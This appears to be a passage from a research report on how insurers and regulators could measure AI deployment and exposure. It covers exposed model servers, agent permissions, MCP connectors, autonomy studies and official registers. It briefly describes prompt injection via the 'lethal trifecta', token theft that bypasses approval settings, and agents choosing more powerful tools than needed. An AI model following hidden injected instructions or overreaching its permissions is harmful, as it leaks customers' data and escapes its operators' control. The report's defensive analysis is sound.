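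Other counts differ widely. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched FOFA, a commercial index of machines on the internet, for 15 kinds of AI software and found 320,102 services, almost half of them Ollama. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, reports 175,000 Ollama hosts (The Hacker News, January 2026). *OllamaDrama* (2026) reports nearly 20,000 from Shodan, another index.

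| Source | What it counts | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Entries in an index, April 20, 2025 | 155,423 |
| Xu and colleagues | Servers that answered on April 25, 2025 | 16,821 |
| Xu and colleagues | Servers that answered on February 13, 2026 | 16,059 |
| Xu and colleagues | Different addresses over a year | 152,137 |
| SentinelOne | Different hosts over 293 days | 175,000 |
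| SentinelOne | Hosts in a persistent core | 23,000 |
| *OllamaDrama* | Entries in an index, 2026 | Nearly 20,000 |

The counts mostly agree once they are sorted by what they measure. About 16,000 to 23,000 servers seem to be reachable at any one time or to persist, and the two long scans each accumulated 150,000 or more addresses. The April 2025 index count is the exception, at about nine times the count from the direct scan five days later. Index entries for machines that no longer answered may explain much of that gap. An insurer that used the index figure as the number of self-hosted models in use would overestimate it by almost a factor of ten.

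Identifying the deployer behind an address is harder still. Cloud companies reassign addresses, so one server can appear under several addresses in a month, and one address can belong to several customers in turn. More than a quarter of the addresses that Xu and colleagues recorded appeared on only one day. Fewer than half had an entry in the internet's directory that links an address to a name, and most of those names belonged to a cloud, hosting or telephone company. Only about 9% of all addresses had a custom name that might identify the operator.

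Many of the servers probably don't support a business. The model that Xu and colleagues saw most often was a 271-megabyte file, small enough to fit easily on a phone, and it seems unlikely that many companies would run a claims department on it.

The scans also miss the deployments that matter most. They can't detect a server behind a firewall or login page, on an IPv6 address, or on a port they don't check. They can therefore find a student's exposed server but miss a hospital's properly protected one. Companies that send their requests to a hosted model have no model server of their own to find.

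Some of the machines that scans find aren't real deployments. Security researchers run decoys, called honeypots, that imitate open Ollama servers to attract and study attackers. *OllamaDrama* describes one such project, and a scanner that doesn't recognize the decoy counts it as a model in use. Broad search terms cause other errors. Hou and colleagues' total includes 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, which many people use for general programming without any language model. They also looked for a chat program called Jan by searching page titles for its name, which could match a page about January. They refined their searches and checked a sample by hand, but they don't report how many false matches remained.

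An insurer can avoid some of these problems by checking the internet addresses its policyholders have already given it for cyber cover, rather than trying to identify the owners of 16,000 anonymous servers. A match would show that a policyholder has left a model open to strangers, and the insurer may not have known about that model. Finding no match would show very little, since a company that runs models but secures them would also produce none.

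## Records of what AI systems are allowed to do

Two software companies could send P1 the same number of requests for the same model and have very different exposure. At one, the model drafts release notes, which an editor reads before publication. At the other, it is an agent that installs new code on the servers that customers use for payroll. If an update makes the model more error-prone, the first company gets some bad drafts, while the second may leave 50,000 people unpaid. An internet scan wouldn't show this difference, and P1's logs contain only hints of it. The best evidence is in the companies' own systems for granting the model access.

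CyberCube's *What AI means for insurance risk* draws the same distinction among insurers' customers, between organizations that use AI for internal drafts and those that let it act and decide. It concludes that a single approach to underwriting will not suit both.

### How an agent gets access

Suppose firm B connects HelpDesk, the chatbot it buys from supplier S, to its Microsoft 365 account and its order system. HelpDesk first needs an identity. Many systems give a program its own account, called a service account, so it doesn't have to log in as a person. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works in Microsoft 365. Installing an app creates an entry in the customer's directory, and the customer attaches permissions to that entry. A delegated permission lets the app act for a signed-in user, but only on what that user can access. An application permission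 needs no signed-in user and may cover the whole organization. The permission "User.Read" gives access to one person's profile, while the similarly named "User.Read.All" gives access to everyone's.

This directory is probably the best single source for the permissions field, because B's administrator can look up each app and what it may do. Outsiders can't easily reconstruct the directory. Longo and colleagues collected data on more than 8,000 Microsoft 365 apps and found both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. They had to install apps in a test account to see many of the permissions, and their software did this successfully for only 432.

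HelpDesk then receives an access token, which it presents with each request. Most web services issue tokens through a standard called OAuth, in which a user or administrator agrees to a list of "scopes", such as reading orders or issuing refunds. Giving consent and issuing the token can both leave a record. But scopes are broad, and *Beyond OAuth* points out that a service can't distinguish between two actions if the scope permits both. For example, a refund that a customer requested looks the same as one that nobody requested. Anyone else who obtains the token may also be able to use it, as thieves did in 2025 with tokens from Salesloft Drift, a sales chatbot.

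The next step is to connect the model to tools, which HelpDesk could do through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server offers a list of tools, perhaps one that looks up an order and another that issues a refund, and the agent chooses among them. Developers usually add a server by naming it in a settings file. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) found that 85.2% of 1,723 applications on GitHub used such files but that no common name for them had emerged, so a security team can't find every connection by searching for one file name. If the server runs on an employee's own computer, the file may be the only record of it.

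An MCP server that runs elsewhere can itself connect to another service. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 119 such servers that use OAuth and found that 81 did this. B's order system might then log a refund under the MCP server's name, without showing that HelpDesk requested it. The public list of MCP servers is little help in reconstructing past permissions because it keeps no versions of tool definitions, according to *Same Name, Different Server*, a 2026 census of the 21,643 servers on the list in August. If a tool that used to read orders can now edit them, the list has no earlier definition that would show the change.

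B also decides which actions need a person's approval. This rule is often set in the agent's own software, not in the token. Claude Code, for example, has a settings file that permits or blocks particular tools, as Stein (2026) notes in *How are AI agents used?* The software can also log each tool use, with its inputs and result. Insurers will probably want this log, according to IT Brew's *How to prepare as cyberinsurers incorporate AI risks* (2025).

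These permissions can also grow during a task. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 revision of MCP clarifies how an agent can ask for more access partway through and keep what it already had. The database should therefore record the access an agent received at installation, the most it can ask for, and who has to approve the request.

### A scale from reading to changing without approval

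An exposure database needs a scale for what an AI system can do to the organization and its customers. The table shows a proposed scale, applied to HelpDesk at firm B. Researchers already rate agents by autonomy, which is different from exposure. One common autonomy scale has five levels based on the user's role, from an operator who directs each step to an observer who only watches. An agent that summarizes the news all night with nobody present would be near the top of that scale, although it can't change anything.

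| Level | What the AI system may do | HelpDesk at firm B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Look up information | Reads orders and delivery records to answer customers |
| 2. Recommend | Propose an action that a person then carries out | Suggests replacing a damaged item; a clerk enters the order |
| 3. Change with approval | Carry out an action after a person agrees | Prepares refunds above $50; a clerk clicks "approve" |
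| 4. Change without approval | Carry out an action by itself | Pays refunds of up to $50; changes delivery addresses |

HelpDesk operates at all four levels, so B should give a level for each function. A single rating of 4 would be correct as a maximum, but would wrongly suggest that HelpDesk can order replacements by itself.

The most important boundary is between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, HelpDesk has no permission to order a replacement, so the order system would reject the request. At level 3, HelpDesk has permission to pay a large refund, and only its own settings make it wait for the clerk. Someone who stole its token could skip the clerk and pay the refund directly, so level 3 offers no more protection against that attacker than level 4. A stolen token would not be enough if the order system itself required the clerk's confirmation, so the record should state which system enforces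 the approval.

This also means no single record gives the level. The directory and the token show whether HelpDesk can issue refunds, and its settings show whether it has to ask first. Only B's staff can say whether a clerk checks a level 2 suggestion before acting on it or just copies it.

A low level doesn't always mean low exposure, because read access can lead to serious harm. Leung and colleagues discuss a combination that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page, and an agent with all three may follow those instructions and send the private data out. HelpDesk has all three even without the refund tool, because it reads order histories, receives messages from strangers and sends replies. The database could record this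 combination in a separate yes-or-no field.

The levels also don't measure reach. Microsoft rates its own permissions from 1 to 4, and *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) tested how well those ratings separate alternatives. It looked for pairs of permission sets that were each just sufficient for the same task, but where neither was a subset of the other. In Microsoft's two main modes of access, the ratings were equal for 67% and 74% of the pairs. In one such pair, both permissions had the top rating, but one covered 355 endpoints (addresses where software can request an operation) and the other covered 11.

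An exposure record should include a limit for each permission level, such as the number of customer records the agent can read or the most it can pay per transaction and per day. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes five points where an agent can be restricted, including the tools it sees, the amount or recipient it may enter, and what it may pass on to another agent. The restriction on amounts is the most useful to an insurer because it is already in dollars.

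General-purpose tools are the hardest to assign to a level. An agent that controls a web browser can do anything its logged-in accounts permit, from reading a newspaper to emptying a bank account. Unless the organization restricts which sites the agent can use, the safest entry is level 4.

### What researchers have measured

Nobody has yet counted how many organizations are at each level, but several research groups have collected some of the relevant data. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agent products. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, classified the tools that developers publish for agents. Zhou and colleagues examined the MCP servers that anyone can reach over the internet. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed what agents built on Claude did. Of these four studies, only Anthropic's was done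 by the company whose product it measured.

| Study | What it counted | Main results for exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Staufer and colleagues | 30 products, from public information up to the end of 2025 | 20 support MCP; 12 offer no usage monitoring, or only notices about usage limits |
| Stein | 177,436 public tools, November 2024 to February 2026 | Tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of downloads |
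| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live MCP servers | 40.55% required no authentication |
| Anthropic | 998,481 tool calls through its API | 73% appeared to involve a person; 0.8% appeared irreversible |

The AI Agent Index has 45 fields for each product, including its models, tools, approval rules and emergency stops. It is useful for tracking exposure mainly because it links products to models. Almost all of the 30 agents it covers rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so an insurer whose policyholders name 30 different agents may have only three main dependencies. Nine of the products explicitly let the customer choose among providers, so the insurer still has to ask policyholders using those products which provider they chose.

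The index can't show an agent's permission level, because the customer sets it. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets businesses build agents that run on OpenAI's models. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but a customer can set up an agent that starts automatically and acts without approval. Two customers using the same product could therefore be at levels 3 and 4. The researchers also relied on what developers disclose and didn't test the agents. They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, and more than half of the safety fields were empty.

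Stein measured tools and found a strong trend toward ones that change things. The number of public MCP servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. But a published payment server may have no users, and the download figures cover only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. The analysis also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so if a developer installs a server only to read files, the analysis also counts a use of any file-deletion tool on it. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The data also leave out the ready-made connectors in chatbots such as Claude, which many office workers would use to link an AI system to their email.

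Estimates of how many servers are unprotected depend heavily on the definition used. *Exposed by Design* reports that 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth, while Zhou and colleagues report that 40.55% of the servers they studied required no authentication. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a server without OAuth may still require a fixed key. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 69.55% of servers lacked OAuth, so the two samples differ by much less than the first two figures suggest. An insurer can't treat the 40.55% as the share of businesses that leave their agents' tools unprotected, because most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined in a random selection were tests or demonstrations. One, however, was a real customer database that a company had meant to keep internal, and it exposed more than 5,000 records.

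Anthropic's study comes closest to the level at which agents operate. Its averages are reassuring, but they are taken over tool calls rather than deployments, so busy coding agents count the most. Even 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 irreversible actions. Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls, and Claude sometimes labeled a call as having human involvement when it had none, so the 73% is an upper estimate for what Anthropic could observe. But customers may have people check the results later, which Anthropic can't see.

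The study also gives reason for caution about level 3. People were involved in 87% of the calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. Anthropic argues that experienced users haven't given up oversight, because they also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. That is a fair argument for programmers who watch the agent work, but it is less reassuring for HelpDesk, which answers customers at 3 a.m., when nobody may be watching.

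Even where a person approves an action, they may not have checked it. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* highlights that people approved 93% of agents' permission requests. Nearly all the requests may have been sensible, or people may have stopped reading them. An insurer could tell the difference by asking B to insert a few wrong refunds and counting how many the clerks reject.

No public index will have an entry for an agent that a company builds itself. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's possible impact and human oversight from its code, without running it. The company or its supplier could do this privately and give the insurer only the scores.

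### Vendors' figures and unapproved AI use

Security companies publish many numbers on agents' access, which they also sell products to control. In a survey on the Cloud Security Alliance's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* page, 92% of security leaders were concerned about the effect of AI agents on security. This figure doesn't show how many agents their organizations run, or whether any of those agents can change a production system.

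Telemetry, data that software collects automatically, is better evidence because it records what accounts do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's analysis of several clouds, in which the accounts of people and programs used only 1% of their permissions. The vendor's customers may not be typical, and most of those accounts probably did not belong to AI agents. But a company that adds an agent to such a system could easily give it an existing account with far more access than the agent needs.

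Neither kind of figure settles how much AI is in use without approval, often called shadow AI. A survey is a weak instrument here, because a security chief can't count tools that employees haven't mentioned. Permission records can reveal some of them, depending on how the employee uses the tool:

- **Connected to a company account.** An employee gives an AI notetaker access to their work calendar. This creates an entry in the company's directory, which an administrator can compare with the list of approved apps.
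- **Run on the employee's computer.** A programmer installs a local MCP server and gives it their own key. The connection is in a file on the laptop, and the agent's actions may appear in other systems' logs under the programmer's name.
- **Used through a personal account.** A manager pastes a contract into a chatbot on their phone. No company system grants any permission, so the only traces may be with the provider.

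The directory works best for the first group, which includes many of the unapproved tools that can reach company data by themselves. Longo and colleagues found apps in their own university's directory that didn't appear in the public sources they searched, though those apps weren't necessarily unapproved or based on AI. The second group is more worrying, because a local coding agent can have all of a programmer's access without having its own entry in the directory.

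### CyberCube's three questions

CyberCube suggests that insurers ask about permissions, controls and monitoring, according to Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance*. The questions are, in short:

1. Do agents have only the access they need, or broad and potentially dangerous access?
2. Do safeguards apply before an agent can take a high-impact action, such as deleting data?
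3. Can the organization see what its agents do, and detect and respond to abnormal behavior?

These are sensible topics, but an applicant could answer all three favorably without giving the insurer anything to put in a database. The first also assumes that the least access an agent needs is always clear. About 30% of the tasks that Xu built from Microsoft's permission tables had no single smallest set of permissions, compared with only 3.2% for Google, though neither sample came from real agents' work. In one Google example, a program that reads information about a project could have either a permission that covers 286 operations, including changes to data, or a read-only one that covers 565. The better choice depends on whether the company worries more about damage or leaks.

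Insurers would learn more by asking for the records that support the answers. For permissions, B could export HelpDesk's entry from its directory and the scopes of its tokens. For controls, it could supply the list of actions that need approval, the dollar limits, and the name of the system that enforces them. For monitoring, it could produce last Tuesday's log of refunds and show who would have noticed if there had been ten times as many. CyberCube also mentions segregation of duties in its April announcement, which means no single person or agent can both start and approve a payment. Insurers can check this in the same records.

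CyberCube's questions are about one applicant at a time, so to measure accumulation the insurer also needs the names of the connectors. If 600 policyholders have given the same MCP server permission to change their customer databases, an attacker who takes over that server could reach all 600, even if each of them answered the three questions well and they use different models.

### Granted or used permission?

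B's directory lists what HelpDesk is allowed to do, which can be far more than B's logs show it has done. Suppose HelpDesk pays 40 refunds a day averaging $30, or $1,200 a day, but its token allows it to refund any of the 12,000 orders from the past 90 days. Those orders average $80, so HelpDesk could refund $960,000 in total, 800 times what it refunds in a day.

One argument for recording granted permissions is that an attacker can use an agent's access to do things the agent has never done. A thief with HelpDesk's token could try to refund all 12,000 orders, and the $50 rule in HelpDesk's settings wouldn't prevent that. Permissions can also be recorded on the day B installs the product, before there are any logs. Even later, logs can miss rare but important actions. For example, an agent that closes the annual accounts may use its most powerful permission only in January. Agents also don't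 reliably limit themselves. In tests cited in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

The reason to record the permissions AI systems use, rather than the ones they are granted, is that nearly all of them are granted too many. The same paper cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, scripts that automate programming chores, had more access than they needed. If an insurer looked only at granted permissions, almost every policyholder would look dangerous, and the insurer couldn't tell which ones are. Adding up those permissions would also produce an accumulation far larger than any plausible loss. Stricter definitions of excess access give lower rates. *SkillScope*, for example, confirmed it in 6,590 of 68,312 public skills for agents, or 9.6%. But even a skill that has only the access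 it needs may go unused, so counting its granted permissions could still overstate exposure.

The better measure depends on the failure. The logs are the right source for an outage, because an outage stops the work HelpDesk actually does. If someone steals its token, the right measure is the full set of permissions it was granted. The exposure from a faulty update falls between the two measures. If customers ask for 200 small refunds a day averaging $30 and the new model approves all of them, B pays $6,000 a day instead of $1,200, but the model is unlikely to refund people who never contacted it.

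If an insurer can collect only one of the two, granted permission is the safer choice for agents that can move money or change records, as long as the entry includes enforced limits. Suppose B caps refunds at $5,000 a day in the order system. A thief who goes unnoticed for two days could then take at most $10,000 instead of $960,000. The cap would also limit losses from the faulty update, and it would leave HelpDesk more than enough for its normal work.

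## Surveys and official registers

Firm B's staff know some things that no directory or log contains, such as how long they could answer customers by phone if HelpDesk stopped. Governments and insurers can collect this knowledge through voluntary surveys, application forms and compulsory registers. This fails when the person who fills in the form doesn't know the answer. B's manager may think of HelpDesk as ordinary customer service software and report that the company uses no AI.

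### The US Census Bureau's question

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the main source on AI use by US companies. The Bureau draws a sample of 1.2 million businesses with employees and sends the form to a sixth of them every two weeks, so each business receives it every 12 weeks. About 117,000 businesses, or about 10%, responded between November 2025 and February 2026, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026).

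Businesses say whether they used AI in the last two weeks. The Bureau has worded this question in three ways:

| Period | Use the question asks about | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to October 2025 | AI "in producing goods or services" | About 10% at the end |
| November 2025 to mid-October 2026 | AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3% at first, 24.6% at the end |
| Since October 19, 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly AI, in any business function | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

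The first change to the survey question nearly doubled measured adoption within weeks. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to uses the old question had missed, such as marketing and administration, rather than to a sudden increase in AI purchases.

The new question also changed how industries compared. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the rate of reported AI use rose by 10.6 percentage points (47%) in professional services and by 7.5 points (159%) in manufacturing. Those figures imply that professional services firms were nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report AI use under the old question, but less than three times as likely under the new one. An insurer that used the old figures to divide its exposure among industries would have assigned far too little to manufacturers.

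Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* mentions a Census economist who objected to the change because the Bureau would lose its record of growth since 2023. That loss matters to economists, but an insurer needs the current level of adoption more than the trend.

The old question was still useful for measuring exposure because it was framed to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A company can usually do without those tasks for a day. But the question could also miss a model that runs the payroll. Asking both questions would give a better idea of dependence than asking either alone.

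The latest change followed an executive order that renamed AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). It doesn't seem to have confused many people so far. According to figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the first result after the change was 0.4 points lower than the last one before it, and the rate had moved by as much as 1.4 points between surveys earlier in the year. But the Bureau added new examples at the same time, including customer service agents and pricing software, so the effects of the new name and the new examples could have cancelled out.

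European statisticians instead give companies a list of eight technologies, such as speech recognition and image recognition, and ask whether they use any of them for any purpose. A manager who would answer that the company doesn't use "AI" may well report software that transcribes phone calls. The St. Louis Fed economists used the European answers to predict that 34% of US companies would report using AI if asked about every purpose, twice the share the Census Bureau found. They think the list may explain part of the gap.

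### Counting companies, workers or losses

Published AI adoption rates for 2026 range from a quarter of businesses to nearly nine in ten. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of their firms used AI. The highest figure comes from the consultancy McKinsey. Benaich notes that 36% of McKinsey's respondents work at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

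Much of the difference between surveys comes from what each one counts. Allen compares three US surveys from late 2025, which found that about 18% of firms had adopted AI, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and 78% of workers were at firms that had adopted AI. All three can be right, because companies with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56.2% of workers, and they adopt AI more often. In the Census figures that Willison charts, 40.7% of these large companies reported using AI by October 2026, compared with 21.1% of companies with five to nine employees.

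An exposure database should weight companies by what they could lose, which none of these surveys measures. Bonney and colleagues come a little closer by asking AI-using businesses which functions they use it for. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Distribution, production and sourcing were among the least common. This suggests that an outage at P1 would disrupt marketing at more businesses than it would disrupt deliveries, although the delivery disruptions might cost more.

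The surveys can also miss AI built into other products. Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) points out that workers may use specialized software without realizing that it contains AI. Bonney and colleagues also found that employees can use AI at firms that haven't adopted it. In late 2025, 10 to 11% of respondents told the Census Bureau that they didn't know whether their business used AI. If the same share still don't know, and all of their businesses use it, the current 25% would become about 35%. That figure would still leave out firms like firm B, whose manager confidently gave a wrong answer instead of saying "don't know".

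### The Bank of England's survey of financial firms

Banks and insurers have limited knowledge of their suppliers' AI, although they should know their suppliers better than most companies do because regulators have made them keep records for years. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the fourth of its kind. According to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026), 77% of respondents said they had a deep knowledge of the AI systems they built themselves, but only 24% said the same of systems from third parties. Most respondents (81%) rely on suppliers' assurances and contracts instead.

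Unlike the Census Bureau, the two regulators ask about individual AI systems, and firms rate how material each one is. Third parties supplied 39% of the systems that firms reported. Among systems rated highly material, they supplied 53%, up from 35% in 2024. But firms now rate only 7% of their systems as highly material, down from 16%, so highly material third-party systems fell from 5.6% to 3.7% of the total. Their number still rose by more than half, because firms reported more highly material systems and third parties supplied a larger share of them. The number is more useful to an insurer than the share of the total, because adding writing assistants lowers that share without making a bank any less dependent on its fraud screening.

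These figures depend heavily on a few companies. The ten firms with the most systems reported 43% of the total, while almost half of firms reported ten or fewer systems. Berchem (2026) notes in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* that the survey was also voluntary. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports 196 responses, only 105 of them to the full survey. The regulators warn that changes in who responds limit comparisons between years.

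The 105 firms also described their agents, and their answers are the nearest thing to a count of organizations by permission level:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within set rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, but need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little live human involvement | 2% |

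The shares overlap because a firm can have several agents. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive work such as making payments, executing trades or approving customer outcomes. The 2% shouldn't reassure an insurer much, because an agent that pays refunds "within set rules" can empty an account if the rules contain no daily limit.

The survey also covers supplier concentration. The three largest cloud and computing companies account for 79% of the relationships firms reported with such suppliers, up from 73% in 2024. The top three model suppliers had 44% in 2024, according to Lewis Silkin (2024). The lower figure for models could be misleading if some firms get a model through a cloud company and report only the cloud company.

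The Bank of England published the results of its 2024 survey by sector, without naming firms, so an outsider can't look up a particular bank. The FCA has since launched a public collection of real examples of AI in finance (FCA (2026)), but these can't show how many firms would stop work at the same time.

### What insurers ask

Insurers could ask their own policyholders better questions. Sellers reports in *Your client’s staff are pasting data into ChatGPT* that UK cyber insurers still have no standard question about how a business uses AI, although some have begun to ask.

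Two US application forms include AI as something the applicant sells. At-Bay's *Technology & Cyber Short Insurance Application* (2026) has checkboxes for ten needs that an applicant's technology might address, including AI-generated content. Philadelphia Consolidated Holding Corp. (2025) asks technology companies what percentage of their revenue comes from AI software and services. Supplier S would have something to enter on either form, but Firm B would not because it only uses S's chatbot.

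A questionnaire from Wisconsin's insurance regulator (OCI) comes much closer to what an exposure database needs, because it asks an organization to list all the AI platforms, models and AI-enabled services it uses. But an organization can list only the AI it knows about, so B could fill in the form honestly and leave HelpDesk out.

Applicants also have a reason to answer vaguely. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* warns that an inaccurate answer about AI could lead an insurer to refuse a claim or rescind the policy. No definition of AI is universally accepted. A cautious lawyer might tell B to write "we may use AI in various functions", which is safe but gives almost no information about how B uses AI.

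A better form could start by asking, without mentioning AI, which software products B uses to take orders, make payments and deal with customers, how long B could work without each one, and when it last tried to do so. B can answer those questions without knowing what a foundation model is, and S can supply the rest.

### The European register of suppliers

The closest existing model for an official exposure database is the European Union's register of technology suppliers to financial firms. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required nearly every kind of financial firm, from banks and insurers to payment and crypto companies, to keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. Each firm files its register with its national supervisor, which passes it on to the EU's three financial supervisory authorities.

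The register lists subcontractors down the supply chain, but normally only for services that support critical functions. Suppose that two European payment companies buy HelpDesk from S, which relies on P1 as a subcontractor, and that only the first company uses it for a critical function. The first company would list S at rank 1 and P1 at rank 2, while the second would normally list only S. A supervisor who searched for P1 would find only the first company, although an outage at P1 would cut both off from HelpDesk.

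The authorities have used the registers to decide which suppliers to oversee directly. DORA requires them to consider how a supplier's failure would affect the financial system, how important its customers are, whether those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 companies for direct oversight. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing foundation models.

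Britain's Treasury has designated four suppliers as critical to the financial system: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Supervisors were due to start overseeing them in July 2026, according to Wraight. The same four groups appear on the European list.

The first European list doesn't show whether financial firms depend on OpenAI or Anthropic, because it relied on registers from early 2025 and the register makes AI hard to see. Firms choose from 19 types of service, which include three for cloud services but none for AI. A bank that contracts directly with model provider P1 would name P1, so a supervisor who already knew the company could find it. If the bank instead bought P1's model through host H, it would name H, and the entry might look the same as one for file storage.

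Better data quality wouldn't solve this. The checks from the 2024 trial run can detect a missing code or a mismatched identifier, but not that a payment company wrongly left out P1. A register may pass every check and still not show any of the models its firm depends on.

In an additional field, firms could mark each service that needs a hosted AI model to work and name the model's provider, or enter "unknown" if the supplier won't say. Supervisors could then see how often each provider appears and which suppliers refuse to answer.

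### Government inventories

Governments also publish registers of AI, mainly so that citizens can see how officials use it. None of them was designed to measure accumulation.

| Register | Who files | Useful for exposure | Main gap | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU financial register | Financial firms | Suppliers, subcontractors, reliance ratings | No field for an AI model | In force; not public |
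| US federal inventory | Federal agencies | Purpose, stage, vendor | No version, host or fallback | In force; mostly public |
| UK transparency records | Central government bodies | Supplier, model, human review | Only tools that influence decisions or deal with the public | In force as policy; public |
| EU database of high-risk AI | Suppliers of high-risk systems; public bodies that use them | Product and purpose | No private users | Duties not yet in force |

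The US inventory is the broadest of the three government registers. Agencies listed more than 1,700 uses in the 2024 edition, but common tools such as drafting assistants may not have their own entries.

The British records have the best fields. Departments describe the model behind a tool, its supplier, how often officials use it, and how people review its output. Few registers cover human review. But the answers are in prose, and "a caseworker considers each recommendation" doesn't show how long the caseworker has to do so. Publication was also slow at first. The government made the records compulsory for central departments in February 2024 but had published only 33 by January 2025.

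Under the EU's AI Act, companies will have to register high-risk AI systems in a European database before they sell them. Public bodies will also have to register their use of such systems, but private companies won't. An entry for a hiring tool might therefore show that a city government uses it but omit 3,000 private employers that also use it. The database will also omit most ordinary office uses of AI, including writing assistants that many organizations use, because the law doesn't class them as high-risk.

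### Power, water, health and transport

The sectors whose failure would hurt the most people have some of the poorest records of AI use. No public register appears to list which power, water or transport operators depend on which AI models.

Health care has the most data. In the Census survey for late October, 25.3% of US health and social assistance businesses reported using AI, about the same as businesses in general. Nursing and residential care facilities had used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care, according to Kent Applied. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes a list of more than 1,000 AI-enabled medical devices. The list names each device and its maker but, like an AI bill of materials, doesn't identify the users. Someone would have to match it to purchasing records to find out which hospitals use each device.

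Transport is harder, partly because the Census Bureau's survey leaves out railroads and the Postal Service (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, 2026). The survey covers businesses, so it probably also misses the many water systems that US towns and counties run themselves.

Regulators do have lists of the operators. EU cybersecurity rules require member countries to keep a list of the essential companies and public bodies in these sectors, and North American grid operators must identify the computer systems that the grid depends on. Neither requirement is about AI, but both give a future database a starting list of organizations to ask.

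A useful record of these operators would have to distinguish foundation models from other AI. A water company might predict leaks with a small model on its own machines and answer customers with a chatbot from S. An outage at P1 would stop the chatbot but not the water supply. If the company's entry only said "uses AI", an analyst might wrongly count the water supply as exposed.

### Would a central register help attackers?

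The more complete a register is, the more useful it would be to someone who steals it. An attacker could search it for the gateway that reaches the most banks, then pick out the banks without a fallback. A register of AI would be more useful to an attacker than one of ordinary software because it would also show which agents can move money.

Keeping the register from the public is a partial solution. Only supervisors receive the European financial register, and they publish the names of the designated suppliers but not who depends on them. The AI Act also restricts access to its most sensitive entries. AI that controls critical infrastructure will be registered with national authorities instead of in the central EU database, and police and border systems will be listed in a section closed to the public. In the United States, the national association of state insurance regulators (NAIC) has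 drafted a form for examining insurers' AI systems, the *AI Systems Evaluation Regulator Tool*, and marked it confidential.

Supervisors can also be hacked. In 2025 the OCC, which supervises US national banks, disclosed that intruders had gained access to staff emails containing sensitive information about banks' finances. The amount of information in the central copy therefore also matters.

Attackers can already find much of the basic information in public subprocessor lists. A public list of S's suppliers, for example, reveals the edge from S to P1. The danger comes from adding the fallback, the permissions and the value at stake. A central register could hold only the names of organizations, products and suppliers, with value in broad bands, while each insurer kept the more sensitive fields for its own policyholders. A thief would then need to break into several places to collect all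 the data, but a supervisor could not calculate an accurate total without asking the insurers for their figures.

On balance, the objection is a good reason not to publish a full register. It is much weaker against a restricted register with few fields, because ignorance also creates security risks. If nobody knows that 600 companies have given the same connector access to their customer databases, nobody will think to protect that connector.

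### Would it cost more than it is worth?

Companies already answer questions about technology from regulators, customers, auditors and insurers, and many of them would see an AI register as another form that nobody reads. If 5,000 companies each spent 40 hours a year on it at $75 an hour, it would cost them $15 million a year in total, not including the cost of checking their answers.

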